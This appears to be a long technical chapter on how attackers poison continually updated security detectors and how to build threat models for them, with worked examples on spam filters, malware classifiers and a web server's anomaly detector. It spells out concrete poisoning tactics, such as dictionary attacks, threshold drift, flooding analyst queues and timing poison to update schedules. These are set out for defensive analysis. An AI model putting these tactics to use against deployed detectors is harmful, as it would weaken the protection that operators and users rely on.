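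### What a drift alarm computes

Some alarms compare the events' features. One is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It gives each pair of events a similarity between 0 and 1, then calculates

MMD² = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).

If both batches come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is large enough to indicate a change, the program mixes the two batches, splits them again at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a result at least as large.

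The outlier alarm in the table draws a boundary around one batch and counts how many events fall outside it. Suppose 5 of 50 events lie outside. The ratio of outside to inside events is then 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 lie outside, the ratio is 15/35, or 0.43. The alarm sounds if the difference, 0.32, exceeds its threshold.

Alotaibi and Maffeis compare the detector's scores on old and new events using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of old events but only 70% of new ones score below some value, the gap at that value is 20 percentage points. The test becomes very sensitive with large batches. With their batches of 50,000 old and 50,000 new events, a gap of about 0.9 percentage points triggers an alarm at the usual 5% significance level. A change that small may not affect accuracy.

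A test for shift can also miss a decline in performance. On a third power-grid device, weekly false alarms rose from 14 to 79 over the 18 weeks, yet Han and colleagues' test detected no significant shift.

Other alarms track the detector's errors directly. Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that researchers consider these more reliable, but such alarms need correct labels, which are rarely available when a malware classifier is in use.

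None of these calculations shows who caused a change or why. Suppose 1% of a batch of 50,000 events are attacks that score higher than any benign event, while the benign traffic has not changed. The gap between the distributions is then one percentage point, enough to set off the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm. A redesigned website could produce the same gap. Han and colleagues conclude that people have to label some of the drifting samples, because an anomaly detector cannot separate harmless change from real anomalies. An attacker may also target the labeling, by influencing which samples reach the analysts.

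Slow changes are harder to catch, whatever their cause. The MMD alarm compares each batch only with the one immediately before it, so a change spread over a hundred batches may never make two consecutive batches differ enough to set it off, which helps an attacker who poisons the data gradually. The outlier alarm keeps the same boundary until it goes off, so slow changes can add up and eventually trigger it.

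### Drift alarms and poisoned samples

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) checked whether drift alarms coincide with poisoned samples. They used traffic from internet-connected devices to train five kinds of classifier that learn from a stream of events. They poisoned between 0% and 100% of the training samples, either by changing the labels or by adding random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. Most of their analysis concerns the Early Drift Detection Method, which counts the events between consecutive classification errors and signals drift when errors come closer together.

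In the label attacks, no alarm coincided with a poisoned sample. In the noise attacks a few did, but never more than one per test. One classifier set off 24 alarms when 40% of its training data was poisoned, and only one of them coincided with a poisoned sample.

These numbers are implausibly low. If 40% of a stream is poisoned, 24 alarms at random positions should fall on about ten poisoned samples. In the label attack at 100%, one classifier set off ten alarms and none matched a poisoned sample, even though every training sample had a false label. This could not happen if the alarms and the poisoned samples came from the same stream and the researchers counted every match. The overlap therefore can't show how well an alarm finds poisoning.

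The number of alarms is more informative, though it did not follow the amount of poisoning either. With label attacks, a simple decision-tree classifier set off 13 alarms on clean data, 13 at 40% poisoning and 10 at 100%. One weakness of this comparison is that the classifier's scores on clean data match what it would get by always choosing the most common class. Nwokoye and colleagues warn against treating detected drift as conclusive proof of poisoning. Operators should be equally wary of treating a lack of alarms as proof that the data are clean. An alarm is a reason to inspect the data before retraining on them, and a system that retrains automatically after each alarm skips that inspection.

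### When the detector can stay frozen

Before comparing a frozen model with an updated one, the operator should set separate limits on how many more attacks the frozen model may miss and how many more false positives it may produce. Freezing is justified if both increases stay below their limits in every test period, over a span at least as long as the model's planned life. An average is not enough, because an attacker can wait for the worst month. The span should also include the kinds of change the operator expects, such as a new version of the site.

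The test has to be large enough to support the decision. With 1,000 labeled attacks in a period, a measured recall of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a test of that size can't reliably confirm that the loss is below one point. Past traffic may also include traffic sent by an attacker, so some of the apparent benefit of updating could come from adapting to the attacker. If updating gains only a little, freezing the detector is usually safer because it prevents poisoning through live traffic.

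The rest of the detector, including its threshold, must stay frozen too. A detector whose model is frozen only until a drift alarm goes off is still continually updated, just infrequently, and an attacker who can set off the alarm can influence when the updates happen.

If freezing the detector is impractical, retraining it only on data the attacker cannot reach would keep training and detection separate for each version. But the change is often in the live traffic, and test traffic generated by the operator's staff would not contain it. Once the operator retrains on live traffic, the threat model has to cover updates.

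The assessment should cover unplanned updates as well. On the power-grid device whose services started in a new order, the detector produced about 45 times as many false alarms after one system update as it had in week 1. Few operators would tolerate that until the next scheduled release, and an emergency retraining would probably use whatever the device had logged since the update, including any data an attacker had inserted.

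## Tracing how new data reach the next model

An attacker's data can reach the next model through an emergency retraining on whatever a device has logged. Most continually updated detectors have several routes for an attacker's data. Together they make up the update path, which covers everything that happens to an event from when the detector observes it until it influences the next model.

The path is easiest to draw backwards. The operator starts with the files that the training program reads, finds the program or person that wrote each one, and continues until every line ends at someone who supplies data. For each point, the operator notes who supplies, selects and labels the data, and how long the data's influence lasts.

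An email that a spam filter will later train on comes from a stranger. The current filter sorts it into the inbox or the spam folder, and the user labels it by correcting the filter or leaving the email where it is. The email then stays in the training set until the operator drops it. The filter's sorting can affect the label. Huang and colleagues point out that users may notice spam among their normal mail and train the filter on it, but are less likely to notice a legitimate email in the spam folder. They also observe that the previous model usually selects or labels some of the data for the next one. The operator should mark every point where this happens, because the current model's errors can enter the next model there.

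### Why adding data is enough

Most outsiders, like those who send requests to the web server, can only add data. They can still influence the model, because a learning algorithm works with averages and proportions, and new data change both.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a dictionary attack, which uses whole dictionaries to make SpamBayes reject legitimate mail. The paper assumes that new data reach the filter when an organization retrains it periodically, for example every week, on everyone's mail. The attacker writes the body of some emails but not the headers, and the organization correctly labels all of the attacker's emails as spam.

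SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers that contain the word w. Before some smoothing, the score is

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)).

Suppose there are 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and "turbine" occurs in ten of the legitimate emails and none of the spam, so its score is 0. If the attacker sends 101 spam emails that contain the word, its score rises to 0.91. If those emails also contain a common word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam emails, that word's score rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate email, but as Huang and colleagues explain, the email will probably contain several rare words. An attacker who includes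 a whole dictionary in the spam raises the scores of nearly all of them.

Nelson and colleagues' most effective realistic word list contained 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. When attack emails made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

They also tested a narrower attack, which a company might use to stop a competitor's bid from arriving. The attacker guesses some of the words in the bid and sends spam that contains them. With 300 attack emails and a training set of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targeted emails. That test used only 20 targets, so the 60% figure is approximate.

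The attacker's share of the data in such a study depends on whether the analyst counts messages or words. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail together, or about 86% of the total. An analyst who limits the attacker to 2% in a threat model should therefore specify the unit, since a limit on messages does little to limit the number of words if each message can be any length.

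When space is limited, adding data also removes data. An outsider who adds 500 requests to a full sliding window pushes out the 500 oldest, even without permission to delete anything.

An outsider can even alter records that contain other people's data. Huang and colleagues studied a detector for a backbone network in which each training record held the volume of traffic on each of 54 links during a period of time. Nobody can insert an extra period, but anyone who sends more traffic over a link changes that period's record, which also includes everyone else's traffic. The term "append-only" therefore also needs a definition, because a person who can only add packets may still be able to change every record in the training set slightly.

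### Events the current model accepted

The simplest update rule trains the next model on whatever the current one accepted as normal. The current model's boundary is then the only limit on what an outsider can add to the training data.

If the detector catches 98.7% of exploits, as the one Kloft and Laskov tested did, 1,000 exploit attempts will leave about 13 exploits in the next training set as examples of normal traffic. Removing detected attacks before retraining leaves these 13 in, because the detector missed them. Huang and colleagues sanitized their backbone detector's data this way every week, but the events it had missed stayed in, and an attacker could build on them over many weeks.

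False positives also affect the next round of training because rejected requests never enter the training data. Attack traffic inside the current boundary therefore influences where the next one is drawn, but legitimate traffic outside it does not.

### Labels the model assigns itself

A classifier needs examples of both classes, and correct labels are slow and expensive to get. Some designs therefore let the classifier label new data itself and train on the labels it is most confident about, a method called pseudo-labeling. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) used it in *ADAPT* to retrain malware detectors, once a month in most of their tests. Each new training set combined the original labeled files with files that the previous model had labeled.

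A file enters training only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and ADAPT uses a separate threshold for each class. On one Android dataset, the best starting thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for the label "benign" and 0.63 to 0.70 for "malware". Alam and colleagues reason that malware may imitate benign software, whereas benign developers have no motive to make their apps look malicious. The claim about benign developers no longer holds for all harmless files once an attacker uploads some to mislead the detector.

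The thresholds also move with the data. For each class, the new threshold is

λμ + (1 − λ)τ,

where τ is the starting value, μ is the model's average confidence in the new files it assigned to that class, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and both τ and μ are 0.97 for benign files, so that the threshold is 0.97. An outsider now uploads many harmless files that the model only just considers benign, and the average falls to 0.87. The threshold drops to 0.92. A malicious file that the model considers 94% likely to be benign would previously have stayed out of the training set, but now enters it as a benign example. The outsider has changed the fate of that file without touching it.

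Self-labeling can reinforce a model's errors even without an attacker. On the same Android dataset, with five and a half years of test data, ADAPT reduced a tree-based classifier's false negative rate from 42.7% to 22.2%, close to the 17.6% achieved by retraining on correct labels. But self-labeling also raised the false positive rate from 0.97% to 2.26%, while correct labels lowered it to 0.67%. The model had labeled some benign apps as malware and then learned from those mistakes, and the problem worsened after about four years.

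Researchers call this self-poisoning. An older method that Alam and colleagues tested on Windows files ended with a false positive rate of 91.8%, compared with 3.5% for a similar classifier that never updated. They attribute such failures partly to self-poisoning and partly to unsuitable thresholds, since they had tuned every method on a different Windows dataset. The older method also updated itself without reusing the original labeled files, so it had no fixed set of correct labels to limit the effect of its own errors.

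They did not test deliberate poisoning, and they describe defending against it as an open problem. Their results are still a useful warning, because the model already tends to train on its own errors, and an attacker only has to make that tendency worse.

### Samples chosen for analysts

In active learning, an algorithm picks a few new samples, human analysts label them, and the model retrains on the labelled samples. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) call this the predominant technique for countering drift in malware detection.

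Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) developed an influential version for Android malware. Their neural network learns to place apps from the same malware family close together, and analysts label the apps it is least certain about. According to Alam and colleagues, this kind of selection can cut labeling work by up to a factor of eight.

Alam and colleagues also compared ways of choosing 50 apps a month for analysts to label, from an average of about 1,200. A tree-based classifier reached an F1 score of 62.5% with 50 random apps and 81.3%, almost 19 points higher, with the 50 it was least certain about. Chen, Ding and Wagner's method scored 68.5% with the same number of labels. An attacker who can interfere with the selection can remove some of the benefit of choosing apps well.

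An outsider can spoil it by using up the analysts' time. If the outsider uploads 40 harmless but very unusual apps and the algorithm ranks them above everything else, only ten places remain for real changes. The analysts may label all 40 correctly and still learn little about new malware that month, and the next model is trained without the malware they had no time to examine.

#### Getting past both the classifier and the drift detector

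*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examined a system in which a drift detector ranks new files by how unusual they are and analysts inspect the top 500. The study used one set of Windows files and one of Android apps. The Windows classifier was trained on about 22,300 files dated up to September 2019. The drift detector then ranked 6,212 files from November, of which the analysts inspected 500, or about 8%. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified a malicious file as benign and the file stayed out of the top 500.

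The attacker knew 10% of the training files and used them to build substitute models to prepare the attack. To keep the malware working, the attacker could only increase feature values, and on Windows could change only 17 of the 2,381 features. The attacker computed one set of changes and applied it to every malicious file.

Against the Windows classifier alone, larger changes worked better. The classifier accepted 77.7% of the malware when the attacker could change each of the 17 features by up to a quarter of its range, 97.6% when the limit was half the range, and all of it when the limit was three quarters.

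The result was different when the attacker also had to get past a drift detector called CADE. Beyond a certain size, larger changes made the combined attack less successful. CADE uses an autoencoder to compress each file into a few numbers, then measures the file's distance d from the centre of each class. If m is the median distance for that class's training files and b is a constant, the file's score for the class is

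|d − m| / (b · m).

CADE takes the lower of the benign and malware scores, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits neither class. Large changes pushed malware across the classifier's boundary, but they also produced combinations of features that no ordinary file had. The classifier labeled these files benign, but CADE sent them to an analyst.

Transcendent, the other drift detector in the study, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes. It does not flag a file deep inside the benign side, even if no real benign file is nearby. Large changes that CADE would flag could therefore pass Transcendent, so an operator cannot assume that test results for one drift detector apply to another.

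Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning. The attacker added the same changes to harmless files, and the defender trained on them with the correct label, "benign". The attacker wanted the next model to associate the changes with benign files and so accept malware that carried them. Against the Android classifier, 4,000 such files raised the attack's success rate from about 72% to 88% when the attacker could change 50 features.

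With the largest changes, the Windows classifier accepted all the altered malware, both with 100 poisoned files and with none. The study's highest success rates are therefore weaker evidence of poisoning's effect than they appear.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the combined attack less successful. CADE's autoencoder has to reconstruct each training file from its compressed form, so it must keep different files apart. When there were many poisoned files near the benign centre, the smaller autoencoder could not keep them apart there and moved them outwards, along with malware that carried the same changes. In one Windows test, the average distance of that malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. The effect depends on the size of the model, so a defender should not count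 on it.

The poisoner's harmless files must look unusual enough to the drift detector to enter the training set, while the later malware must look ordinary enough to avoid inspection. The study does not fully test whether the harmless files would get in, because it covers a single update, assumes that all the newly added training files come from the attacker, and adds up to 4,000 of them, eight times as many as its analysts can inspect. It does show that analysts who label every file correctly can still pass on poisoned data.

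#### When monthly labeling may be unnecessary

On the same collection of Windows malware, Saul and colleagues found that monthly updates raised a standard classifier's detection rate from 93.6% to 95.8% over about a year. Their own system reached 96.4% without retraining. It combines a standard classifier with detection rules that a language model wrote from reports of what malware did when it ran. A system like this could close the channel through the analysts. But the language model, Gemini 3, is several years newer than the 2019 and 2020 malware in the test, so its training data may have included information about some of it. An operator would have to check the result on malware that appeared after the language model's training.

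### User reports and shared malware collections

User reports let outsiders supply labels as well as data. Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that people in a small organization would deliberately mislabel mail to damage their own filter. But anyone can open a public webmail account, and some of those users may be malicious. Suppose 200 people report a message as spam, while an attacker uses 1,000 accounts to mark it as legitimate. If the provider counts every report equally, the attacker's reports outnumber the others five to one. The next filter will then let more of these messages into inboxes, including the attacker's, and the attacker can mark them as legitimate again.

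An attacker without such accounts may be able to trick honest users into mislabeling messages. Huang and colleagues considered it hard to make people label spam as legitimate, but easier to make them label a strange-looking harmless message as spam. The dictionary attack only needs its messages to be labeled as spam, which is one reason they studied attacks that block good mail.

Someone who uploads a file to a shared malware collection can choose the file but not its label, which comes from antivirus programs or another outside source. Yang and colleagues used poisoned files that were harmless and correctly labeled, and assumed that the defender received too many files to notice small changes in them.

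These platforms also give attackers feedback. Saul and colleagues cite research which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no scanner detects them. The service may keep those drafts, which can help defenders recognise the finished malware. But if the last draft is labelled benign because no scanner detected it, any company that trains on that label will train its next model to make the same mistake. One upload can affect the customers of several companies, and the file may stay in those companies' training sets for years.

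### Stored examples replayed at each update

Experience replay protects a neural network from catastrophic forgetting by storing some old examples and mixing them into the training data at every update. This reuse also makes the store useful to an attacker, because one bad example in it can influence many later models.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise benign traffic and seven kinds of attack in four stages, with two new classes at each stage. Without stored training examples, its final accuracy was 0.52%, because it had forgotten every class except the last two attacks, which made up 0.52% of the test data. With 10% of each class's training examples stored, its accuracy was 99.94%.

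They then gave an attacker write access to the store. In the first test, the attacker replaced every stored label with a wrong one. Accuracy fell to 0.53% when the store held 1% of each class, and to 0.52% when it held 10%. Because all the labels were wrong in both cases, the test cannot show how much damage a few wrong labels would do.

By this measure, corrupting every label was about as harmful as having no store. It might do less damage on a live network, because benign traffic appeared only in the first of the four stages of the experiment, and the detector relied entirely on the store for benign examples after that. In a separate arrangement with benign traffic at every stage, the detector without a store finished with 77% accuracy. Ariffin and colleagues did not repeat the attacks under that arrangement.

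The second attack was harder to notice. The attacker gave some stored examples a particular pattern of timing between packets and labeled them benign. Overall accuracy was still 99.92% with the smallest store and 97.76% with the largest. Yet in six of nine measurements, the detector accepted between 95% and 100% of attack traffic that carried the pattern. The other three measurements gave impossible rates of 150% to 220%, because the calculation included errors that the newly altered samples had not caused. All three measurements for the largest store were among the six possible results, so the main finding does not depend on the faulty ones.

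Someone who can only send traffic cannot carry out either attack in this form, because both need write access, which requires a break-in, a malicious insider or control of the program that supplies the labels. But an outsider's traffic can still enter the store through normal data collection. If the store keeps a random 1% of each class, about 100 of every 10,000 flows the outsider sends will end up there, and the detector will train on them again at each update until newer examples replace them.

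An outsider may also be able to make a model forget without access to the store. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) altered a small part of the new training data but left the labels correct. They chose the alterations so that training on the altered data would change the model in nearly the same way as training on mislabeled old data. In one test, a model learned to tell apart five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another. Poisoning 1% of the data for the last two pairs lowered accuracy on the first pair from 87% to 72%.

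On small photographs, the same attack reduced accuracy by less than two points. These models replayed artificial examples generated by a second neural network instead of stored real ones, and none of them classified network traffic. The experiments show that protecting the old data may not be enough, but they do not measure the risk to an intrusion detector.

### The path for the web server's detector

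The web server's detector uses only the first of the five channels, since it trains on nothing but accepted requests. Each request follows this path:

| Point on the path | Who or what decides | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | Anyone on the internet | Choose its content, timing and number |
| Program computes features | A fixed rule that counts byte runs | Add text that the server ignores but the program counts |
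| Detector checks the distance | The current average and the fixed radius | Probe the boundary and stay just inside it |
| Request enters the window as "normal" | The same distance check | Push out the oldest request |
| Detector computes a new average | A fixed formula | Affect it only through the requests in the window |

The distance check both selects and labels the data, so nothing independent of the current model examines a request before it counts as normal.

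On a site that accepts 10,000 requests a day, each request leaves the window after a day. Its influence can last longer, because it affects which later requests enter the window, and some of those remain after it leaves.

The drawing also needs a line for the operator. If a redesign of the site puts all legitimate requests outside the radius, the operator might empty the window and refill it with the next 10,000 requests, without applying the distance check that day. An attacker who supplies 500 of them still has a 5% share, but can now place them anywhere. A request 20 radii from the rest pulls the new average 20 times as far as one at the edge of the ball would.

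## Specifying an attacker who acts over time

An attacker who gets 500 requests into the web server's window today faces a slightly different detector tomorrow, and can choose the next 500 to suit it. The one-shot game excludes that second choice because its poisoning ends before there is a detector to observe. Including it requires a sequence of detectors, each produced from the previous one and the latest data.

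### The detector as a sequence of states

Let θ_t be the state of the detector at time t, meaning everything it carries forward: its parameters, its threshold and any stored training data. At each time t an event z_t arrives, and the detector updates:

z_t = a_t with probability ε, or a random draw from P_t with probability 1 − ε

θ_{t+1} = U(θ_t, z_t)

Here ε is the probability that the attacker supplies the event, and a_t is the event the attacker chooses from A, the set of events it can send. P_t is the distribution of benign data at time t, which may drift. U is the update rule. The attacker's strategy, π, is a rule for choosing a_t based on what the attacker has observed so far. The harm h(θ_t) measures how badly the detector performs in state θ_t, for example as the share of exploits it misses. For a classifier, z_t includes a label as well as features.

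On the web server, θ_t is the ordered list of 10,000 stored requests. It has to hold the full list rather than just the average, because the next average also depends on which request is about to drop out. U is the server's usual rule, under which a rejected request leaves θ_t unchanged and an accepted one replaces the oldest. For a detector that retrains periodically, t can count update rounds, in which case z_t is a whole batch and ε applies to each event in it.

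The two-phase model is the special case in which U changes the state up to some time and then returns it unchanged, P_t stays the same throughout, and the analyst counts harm only after the changes stop.

The probability ε resembles the attacker share ν, but with ε the attacker has no control over timing. If ε is 5% and the detector accepts everything, a window of 10,000 requests will usually contain between 455 and 545 from the attacker. A real attacker can send nothing for a month and then send 5,000 requests in an hour. Where timing matters, the analyst should replace ε with a limit on how many events the attacker can supply in any period.

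### What else the analyst has to decide

An attacker's budget needs one limit for each update round and another for the whole attack. An attacker who writes one entire weekly batch a year supplies less than 2% of the year's data, but all the data for that week's update. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) considers a similar attacker, who can reach the data of only one task in a sequence (a task is a batch of data with its own classes or distribution) and never sees the model. It criticises most standard defences for assuming that attackers poison only a small fraction of the training data.

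*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) limits both the number of tasks the attacker can poison and the strength of each attack. It proves that a learner that defends itself by verifying data from one task to the next still converges, provided the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. Ten poisoned tasks in the first 100 and 100 in the first 10,000 would fit that pattern. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can keep poisoning a constant share of tasks, such as every twentieth one.

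The analyst should also state what the attacker observes and after what delay. If responses arrive d steps late, the attacker has to choose a_t using information about θ_{t−d}. The web server refuses a request at once, so d is close to zero. Someone who uploads files to poison a commercial malware classifier may have to wait for its next release to see the effect, and must choose a whole round of uploads before then.

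Poisoning and evasion can succeed together when each would fail alone. Suppose an exploit lies 3 radii from the server's average. Padding alone brings it to 1.4 radii, and poisoning that moves the average 0.5 radii toward the exploit leaves it 2.5 radii away if it is unpadded. Both distances are outside the ball. With padding and poisoning together, the exploit is 0.9 radii from the average, and the server accepts it.

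A defender who notices an attack may stop updating the model or restore an earlier one, so the threat model needs a rule for both. Suppose an operator keeps daily copies for a week, and an attack sets off an alarm on its twentieth day. The oldest copy dates from day 13 and contains 13 days of poisoning. The main formal models of online poisoning don't include such a defender, and their update rule keeps running whatever the attacker does.

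### Learning the update schedule from outside

An attacker who knows the update schedule can time both the poison and the exploit. An operator can keep the schedule secret, but successive versions of a model may reveal it. Fu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Timing is Everything* that someone who can only query a model can often work out when a particular record entered and left its training data.

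Their attacker submits the record to each version of the model and notes the model's confidence in its answer. In their example, confidence settled quickly after the record entered the training set and kept fluctuating after it left. To learn such patterns, the attacker trains a similar sequence of models on other data with known entry and exit times, and fits a neural network to the results.

The attack identified which versions of a model had been trained on a given record, with F1 scores of 84% to 91% on three small language models, each updated 80 times, and 71% to 80% on image classifiers. It needed most of the versions to score this well. On one language model, F1 fell from 90% with all the versions to 73% with half and 48% with a quarter. A simpler method that marked records as present nearly all the time scored 78% with every version available, so even 73% is unimpressive.

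A poisoner could use the same method to find out whether their own uploads reached the training set and how long they stayed there. This is an extrapolation, because Fu and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not influence training, and they tested no security detectors. Their method relies on confidence scores, which the web server doesn't return. An attacker there can run a cruder test by repeating a request from just outside the boundary and noting when the answer changes.

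### Harm at one moment or throughout

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes attackers by when harm counts toward their objective. In the "semi-online" setting, the attacker maximizes h(θ_T), the harm from the final model after T updates. This fits someone who plans a single intrusion on a known date. In the "fully-online" setting, the attacker maximizes the sum of h(θ_t) over all T models, which fits someone who sends malware every day.

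The best time to poison depends on which models the attacker wants to distort. Suppose a detector tracks an average by the rule θ_{t+1} = (1 − η)θ_t + ηz_t, with a learning rate η of 0.01. Each new point z_t gets a weight of 1%, and every later update multiplies that weight by 0.99. After 100 updates 37% of the original effect remains, and after 400 less than 2%. An attacker who needs only the final model should therefore poison late, while one who gains from distorting every model should start early, because an early point affects more of them.

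Wang and Chaudhuri trained linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples, such as emails or images, and let the attacker alter a limited number. When the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, the best attacks on the final model mostly altered examples near the end of the stream. Attacks on the whole sequence of models mostly altered examples near the start on some datasets and were more spread out on others. When the learning rate fell quickly, both kinds of attack came early because later examples had little effect. An attacker who ignored the order of the data did worse than the best attacker who used it.

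These attackers knew the whole stream in advance and could rewrite other people's data, powers that few real attackers have. In the timing analysis of one method, they could alter between 10% and 40% of the stream. The finding about timing is therefore more useful for a threat model than the amount of damage.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) gives the attacker of the final model the more definite goal of bringing that model within a set tolerance of a chosen target. It calls a defence weak if a simple attack succeeds on a small budget, and strong if no attack succeeds on any budget. The standard for a strong defence is demanding but reasonable when the attacker has no deadline, because a defence that only increases the budget an attack needs may only delay the attack.

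### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, took away the attacker's knowledge of the future. Their attacker knows the update rule, the current model and all the data so far, but not the distribution that later data will come from. At each step a data point z_t arrives and the attacker replaces it with a_t, at a cost of

λ · h(θ_t) + c(z_t, a_t).

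In this formula, h(θ_t) measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, c measures how much the attacker altered the data, and λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker minimizes the expected sum of these terms over time, with the value t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. This is a Markov decision process, a standard problem in control theory in which each action adds to the total and also changes the state that the next action starts from.

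The attacker solves this problem approximately by estimating the distribution from past data, planning a number of steps ahead, carrying out only the first step, and then planning again. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a program that tracked the centres of two clusters. The benign data lay around −1 and +1, the program's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for a greedy attacker who minimized the cost of each step separately, 1,265 for the planning attacker, and 1,256 for an attacker who knew all the future data.

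The planner therefore achieved over 99% of the possible reduction, and the greedy attacker about 11%. The planner made large changes early, then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. On ten streams of real data, the greedy attacker did little better than no attack, while the planner matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven streams where it planned 80 steps ahead. An analyst who simulates only greedy attackers could badly underestimate the danger.

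Zhang and colleagues also proved that not knowing the distribution raises the attacker's cost by at most γGD/(1 − γ)², where G is the largest possible cost of one step and D is the distance between the estimated and true distributions, on a scale from 0 to 2. With γ at 0.99, as in their experiments, this limit is 9,900 × G × D. The total cost cannot exceed 100 × G, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence that the attacker loses little.

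The advice to push hard at the start may not apply to a detector that someone monitors. In this model, large changes have a higher cost but never alert anyone. The discount also favours early action, since with a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 69 steps away counts half as much as one now. The model's attacker also intercepts every data point, whereas an outsider can only add requests to the web server's traffic.

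Both studies also keep the benign distribution fixed. Liu and Ditzler noted in 2023 that research on poisoning data streams still made this assumption. Drift would put the attacker's estimates out of date, but it could also help the attacker by moving the detector towards the attacker's target or by making the poisoning look like ordinary change.

### A limit on every adaptive attacker

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives defenders a guarantee against a dynamic attacker, who watches the model and chooses each poisoned point in response. Earlier guarantees covered only backdoors and static attackers, who corrupt a dataset once before training. The new guarantee, called a certificate, is an upper limit on the long-run average of h(θ_t) that holds for any dynamic attacker. It uses the sequence above, with a constant ε and a benign distribution that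 never changes.

To obtain a certificate, the analyst picks a function V that assigns a number of zero or more to every state, and then looks for a constant C such that

h(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ) ≤ C

for every state θ and every event the attacker may send, where E[V(θ′)] is the expected value of V at the next state. Adding up this inequality over T steps cancels all the V terms except those for the initial and final states. Dividing by T shows that the average harm is at most C plus V(θ_0)/T, which shrinks towards zero. The attacker's strategy plays no part in the argument, so C limits all strategies at once.

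This limit can be tight. Suppose a detector tracks an average with η = 0.001, the benign data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker supplies 5% of the points, each at most 10 units from 0. If the harm is the squared error θ², choosing V(θ) = 1,000θ² gives C ≈ 0.256. An attacker who always sends the value 10, without observing the detector, pulls the average to about 0.5 and causes an average harm of 0.253. This is within about 1% of the limit, so adapting would gain almost nothing.

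That conclusion depends on the fixed limit of 10 units. Bose and colleagues likewise restrict the attacker to a set distance from the true benign mean. The web server instead measures distance from its current average, which the attacker is moving, and it discards legitimate requests that fall outside the limit. Bose and colleagues' general theorem allows such a rule, because U can be anything, but they worked out certificates only for averages and linear classifiers without an acceptance test.

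Tests of the certificates for linear classifiers used three image datasets, with the attacker supplying 1% to 5% of the data. Losses under three kinds of simulated attack always stayed below the certificates. A correct upper limit has to pass this test, but passing doesn't show how much more a better attack could increase the loss. The certificates limit the hinge loss, a training loss that is never smaller than the error rate. A certificate of 0.2 would therefore guarantee an average error rate of at most 20%, and one above 1 would guarantee nothing about errors.

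They also report that adding random noise to each update of an average significantly reduced the damage from a dynamic attacker. This is hard to accept, because an attacker who sees the data can work out where the average would be without the noise and attack exactly as before. The noise then only adds to the error. The simulated attacker was probably not the strongest possible.

For a security detector, the long-run average may also be the wrong quantity to limit, since an intruder can wait for a day when the detector performs badly.

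### What low regret guarantees

One branch of learning theory makes no assumptions about where the data come from. In prediction with expert advice, which Barreno and colleagues discussed as a defence in 2010, the defender runs M detectors, called experts, and combines their answers, giving more weight to experts with better records. The attacker may choose a new distribution of events in every round.

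The defender's regret is the total loss of the combined detector minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. For a standard weighting method with M experts and losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret after T events is at most √((T ln M)/2), whatever the sequence of events. With ten experts and a million requests, the combined detector is expected to make at most about 1,070 more mistakes than the best expert, or roughly 0.1% of requests.

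But the best expert may be useless. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests are exploits, and the expert with the fewest mistakes accepts every request, making 1,000 mistakes. A combined detector that copies it has no regret but misses every exploit.

Giving missed exploits more weight still leaves the guarantee too weak to be useful. If a miss counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, the limit on regret grows a hundredfold, to about 107,000. That equals the loss from 1,070 missed exploits, more than the attacker sent. Tighter limits exist when the best expert has a low total loss, but somebody still has to supply that expert, which Barreno and colleagues treat as a separate problem. It becomes harder if all the experts retrain on the same poisoned traffic, since they may then fail together.

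The method also needs the correct label for each event after the decision, which the web server never receives. Regret compares the experts only on the events that occurred, but an attacker who reacts to the detector would have sent different events if the defender had relied on another expert from the start.

### A threat model for the web server

The example site accepts 10,000 requests a day, so its window spans one day. An outside attacker wants to get one working exploit to the server within 60 days. Suppose that whenever the detector refuses more than 1% of a day's requests, the operator stops the updates and restores the copy of the detector from seven days earlier. The attacker chooses π to maximize the probability that the server accepts an exploit before the deadline and before the operator steps in. This goal differs from both of Wang and Chaudhuri's because the attacker needs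 only one success and can choose when to attempt it.

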